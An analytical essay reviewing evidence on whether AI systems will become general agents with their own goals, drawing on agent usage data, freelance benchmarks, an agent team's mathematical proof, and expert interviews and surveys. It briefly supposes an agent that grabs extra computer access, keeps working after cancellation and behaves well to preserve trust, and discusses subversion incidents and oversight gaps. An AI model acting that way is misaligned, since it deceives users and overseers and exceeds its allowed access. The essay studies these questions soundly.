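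Customers adopted these agents quickly, much as Gwern had predicted when he argued that agents would beat tools. Amplifying (2026) counts how many of the code changes proposed publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, carry an AI product's marker. Claude Code's marker appeared on 7,700 proposed changes a week in September 2025 and 1.9 million a week in late November 2026, about one in six of all new ones. People also use Claude Code for tasks other than coding. When Anthropic classified interactive Claude Code sessions by purpose, 17 percent were for operating software, 14 percent for planning or exploring, and 13 percent for producing analysis or prose.

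### Freelance work as a test of breadth

Usage data don't measure how well agents do the work people give them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and counting how often the agent's result was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21 percent each.

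This is a better test of generality than any coding benchmark, because a freelancer's client wants a finished product, whatever skills that takes. A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months suggests that progress has spread well beyond programming. Still, the agent fell short of the professional on most projects, and the average doesn't show how evenly it performed. An agent could score 41 percent by doing moderately well on every project, or by excelling at two-fifths of them and failing badly at the rest. Only the first agent would have the breadth that the argument for catastrophe requires.

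The index also tests ability alone. Each project comes with a client's instructions, and the agent's work ends when it delivers the result.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A large team of agents can do superhuman work under the same conditions. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If every agent worked throughout, the team put in 880,000 hours, about as many as one person would work full time in 440 years.

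The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute bears on how much of the central idea came from AI, but the proof is correct either way, and no human team could have completed it in four days.

This result supports part of MIRI's case, since a team that solves such a problem must have kept pursuing an outcome after its first attempts failed. But OpenAI chose the outcome, and a proof checker could confirm when the team had reached it. The team could pursue its goal with superhuman persistence without any member having a goal outside mathematics. This is close to Drexler's idea of a directed group producing a superhuman result, except that the team's members were general models rather than specialised services.

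### Other people's goals

An agent that books trips and repairs databases is a general agent, because it is able and disposed to act in many kinds of situation when asked. The argument for catastrophe also requires the agent to have goals that conflict with what people want, and records of its work provide much less evidence about whether it does.

Two agents could do every job equally well, with the same success rates, freelance scores and number of lines of code, but have different goals. One might try to do whatever its current user wants, while the other wants access to as many computers as possible and does its jobs so that people keep trusting it. Telling them apart would require looking for a pattern across unrelated jobs. For example, the second agent might ask for slightly more access than it needed when booking trips, repairing databases and doing the accounts, or it might keep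 working after a user had cancelled the job.

Companies have the records that would show such a pattern, but they mostly publish figures on how much agents get done. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that misaligned behaviour is rare in current models but could compound as models build their successors. It also says that people still supply the goals in both engineering and research, and that Claude is much worse than skilled staff at choosing them. This is only weak evidence against the idea that today's agents have goals of their own, because an agent could be bad at choosing useful research goals and still have other goals.

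Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies record the permissions agents hold, the high-stakes decisions in which people use them, and what the paper calls AI subversion incidents. They also want companies to review past work to see how many of AI's errors human reviewers missed. Without that check, a low number of incidents could mean either that agents behave well or that nobody is looking for incidents. The second explanation becomes more likely as agents produce more work than people have time to read, which is already happening with Anthropic's code.

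Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them report incidents. They could look for patterns that a customer, who sees one job at a time, would miss. How much the public learns will depend partly on who controls publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered.

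## Interviews, surveys and literature reviews

Company records show how much AI research is already done by AI, but not whether the pace will keep rising or what goals later systems will have. Several researchers have therefore asked experts what they expect. Most of their questions are about runaway improvement, and few are about whether the resulting system would be a general agent.

### Twenty-five interviews

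For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. They found seven of the participants through published papers on subjects like recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

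Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up researchers' coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects by itself. Their predictions diverged after that.

In 16 interviews, participants doubted on technical grounds that growth would become explosive, so at least 11 people must have been both worried about automated research and sceptical of an explosion. The two views are compatible. In 18 interviews people said that automated research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that laws and institutions wouldn't keep up. A threefold speed-up could be enough to cause both problems. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

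Participants mentioned computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews, followed by data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying out experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student pointed out that a few ideas matter enormously while most are mediocre, and that machine learning models tend to reproduce what is typical in their data. In Anthropic's 2026 records, Claude was much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them, which fits this view.

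Academics were more sceptical than company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work. One PhD student said that an academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more. But some sceptical participants pointed out that these companies have to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Former employees could help to separate these explanations, because they still have their inside knowledge but are no longer paid by the companies. The four in this study had mixed views, and they are too few to show which explanation is right.

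Field and colleagues also define an intelligence explosion as eventually no longer needing human intervention, but none of their 14 main questions is about whether the AI would have goals of its own. Many participants expected "autonomous AI developers", but a system can be autonomous in this sense just by finishing research without help, which a collection of Drexler's separate services might do.

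A startup founder came closest to the general-agent assumption. Current models are excellent at some tasks, such as mathematics, and much weaker at others, such as creative writing. The founder suggested that recursive improvement might require more even abilities, because a model could otherwise get stuck wherever it lacked a skill. If so, an intelligence explosion would require a model with broad abilities, though not one with broad goals.

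Opinion has probably shifted since 2025. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says people now consider recursive self-improvement a real possibility, and the prominent researchers who joined Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper evidently considered it one too.

### Surveys about an intelligence explosion

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from October 2023. The survey got answers from 2,778 AI researchers, 15 percent of those contacted, and asked roughly 300 of them how likely they found an argument for an intelligence explosion to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", better AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". In less than five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to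 become more than an order of magnitude faster".

The median answer was 41 to 60 percent, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), only 21 percent of researchers chose this middle option in 2016, while 26 percent thought the argument quite unlikely to be correct and 12 percent thought it quite likely, so the median doesn't mean that most researchers were undecided.

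Because the argument is worded with "could", someone can accept it and still doubt that an explosion will happen. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely explosive progress would be once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 20 percent within two years of that point and 80 percent within thirty.

They also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits related to agency in 2043. About 82 percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents thought it least likely that any would take actions to attain power, the only trait with a median below an even chance. Many researchers therefore expected resourceful machines without expecting the power-seeking that Bostrom and Omohundro argue follows from having goals.

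The closest newer survey is a small pilot from August 2025. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events of all kinds. They asked for the chance that, at some time before 2029, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When told to assume that AI could beat people at month-long research projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 percent.

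The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the consequences. The experts' median probability was over 18 percent for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration, so the dispute was not mainly about the speed of AI research.

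### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. The dates are nearly 70 years apart, although the two descriptions mean almost the same thing.

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. They asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. This matters because each step in the argument for catastrophe makes the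 story more vivid but also adds something that could fail to happen.

Errors can also arise in reporting a survey's results. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises a survey that asked experts what percentage of the panel would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it.

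### Tools or agents?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about agency more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The survey had 111 respondents with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of the people Field contacted. Among respondents, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", while 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs".

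These answers show that experts are divided about something close to the general-agent assumption. But it is unclear from them how many reject Jebari and Lundborg's argument, because a respondent who expected training to produce such drives by accident could agree with both that argument and the survey statement.

Only 21 percent said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the term. Field's abstract too loosely describes the 21 percent as those who "had heard of" the concept. Some respondents evidently accepted the idea of self-preservation drives without knowing the theory behind it.

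Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave respondents randomly chosen passages to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI, and their opinions hardly changed. This result does not support Field's explanation, though a few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

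### What the literature takes for granted

Two literature reviews, by authors on opposite sides of the wider debate, help to test Jebari and Lundborg's claim that the general-agent assumption is common.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, a literature they criticize for distracting policymakers from present harms. They found that almost none discussed the chips, money and institutions that AI depends on. Instead, the papers portrayed AI as a stand-alone "autonomous agent" whose abilities steadily increase. One paper they quote, by Jilk, combines the two premises. Its intelligence explosion starts with an AI that has "a critical mass of capabilities and drives", so the AI has drives before it improves itself.

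This supports Jebari and Lundborg, but only as an informed impression, because Bareis and colleagues don't count the papers that make the assumption. Their search terms included "rogue AI", which would tend to turn up papers about agents, and they excluded books and forum posts, where much of the debate takes place. They also use "autonomous agent" mainly to criticise writers for treating AI as separate from society, but an AI that depends on power stations and chip factories could still be a general agent. Their criticism of speculation about machine consciousness doesn't affect the assumption either, because an agent in Jebari and Lundborg's sense doesn't have to be conscious.

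In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect sceptical arguments and classify them by the kind of mistake they think each one makes. They are hardly neutral, since Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, as Field notes.

Several arguments in their catalogue deny that advanced AI would be a general agent. One is that AI is only a tool, and the danger comes from people. Another, from the computer scientist Peter Bentley, is that each algorithm solves one kind of problem, so somebody has to invent a new algorithm for every new problem. A third is that a machine would have no incentive to improve itself unless somebody gave it one.

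Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer the third argument by saying that a machine with any goal may upgrade itself to reach that goal more efficiently. This is a good reply if the machine already has a goal and acts on it, but the sceptic doubts that it does. Against the tool argument, they say that a manipulative AI could outwit its owners, which again assumes an agent. They add that a powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which is a different danger. Their reply to Bentley is stronger, though his position concerns only ability. They cite Häggström's point that some algorithms can already solve an open-ended range of problems, and the general models now in use have made Bentley's position very hard to defend.

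The general-agent assumption seems to be common, since critics of the literature complain about it and defenders rely on it when they answer objections. But the catalogue also shows that people have challenged it for years. The better-known objections tend to be about growth in intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh made in 2016, such as diminishing returns and the point that a faster computer isn't necessarily a smarter one.

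### What agreement among experts is worth

Fewer than one in seven of the researchers whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and people who think a lot about automated AI research were probably more willing to talk about it. Twenty participants called it a severe and urgent risk, but the share of all invited researchers who agree could be anywhere from 11 to 97 percent, depending on the views of those who declined. Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus, and they sought out people with contrary views.

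The participants also shared much of their evidence. Several cited METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can finish, for example, so if that trend is misleading, it misled everyone who cited it. Suppose 25 people estimate the same quantity, and half of the variance in their errors comes from a source they share. Averaging removes nearly all of the other half but leaves the shared part, so the average is about as accurate as one from two people whose errors are independent.

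AI researchers' record on long-range questions is also poor. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than three. This should reduce confidence in similar forecasts, although one early success doesn't prove a 50 percent forecast wrong. That doesn't mean researchers also underestimate the chance of an intelligence explosion, which, unlike solving a famous problem, requires each advance to speed up the next.

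Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right. Experts have had no such feedback on intelligence explosions or superintelligent agents, because nobody has seen either. Their reasons may therefore be more useful than the number who agree. For example, if an expert argues that AI is bad at judging which research ideas are good, companies can test this by having their models rank proposed experiments, running a random sample of them, and checking whether the experiments they ranked higher did better.
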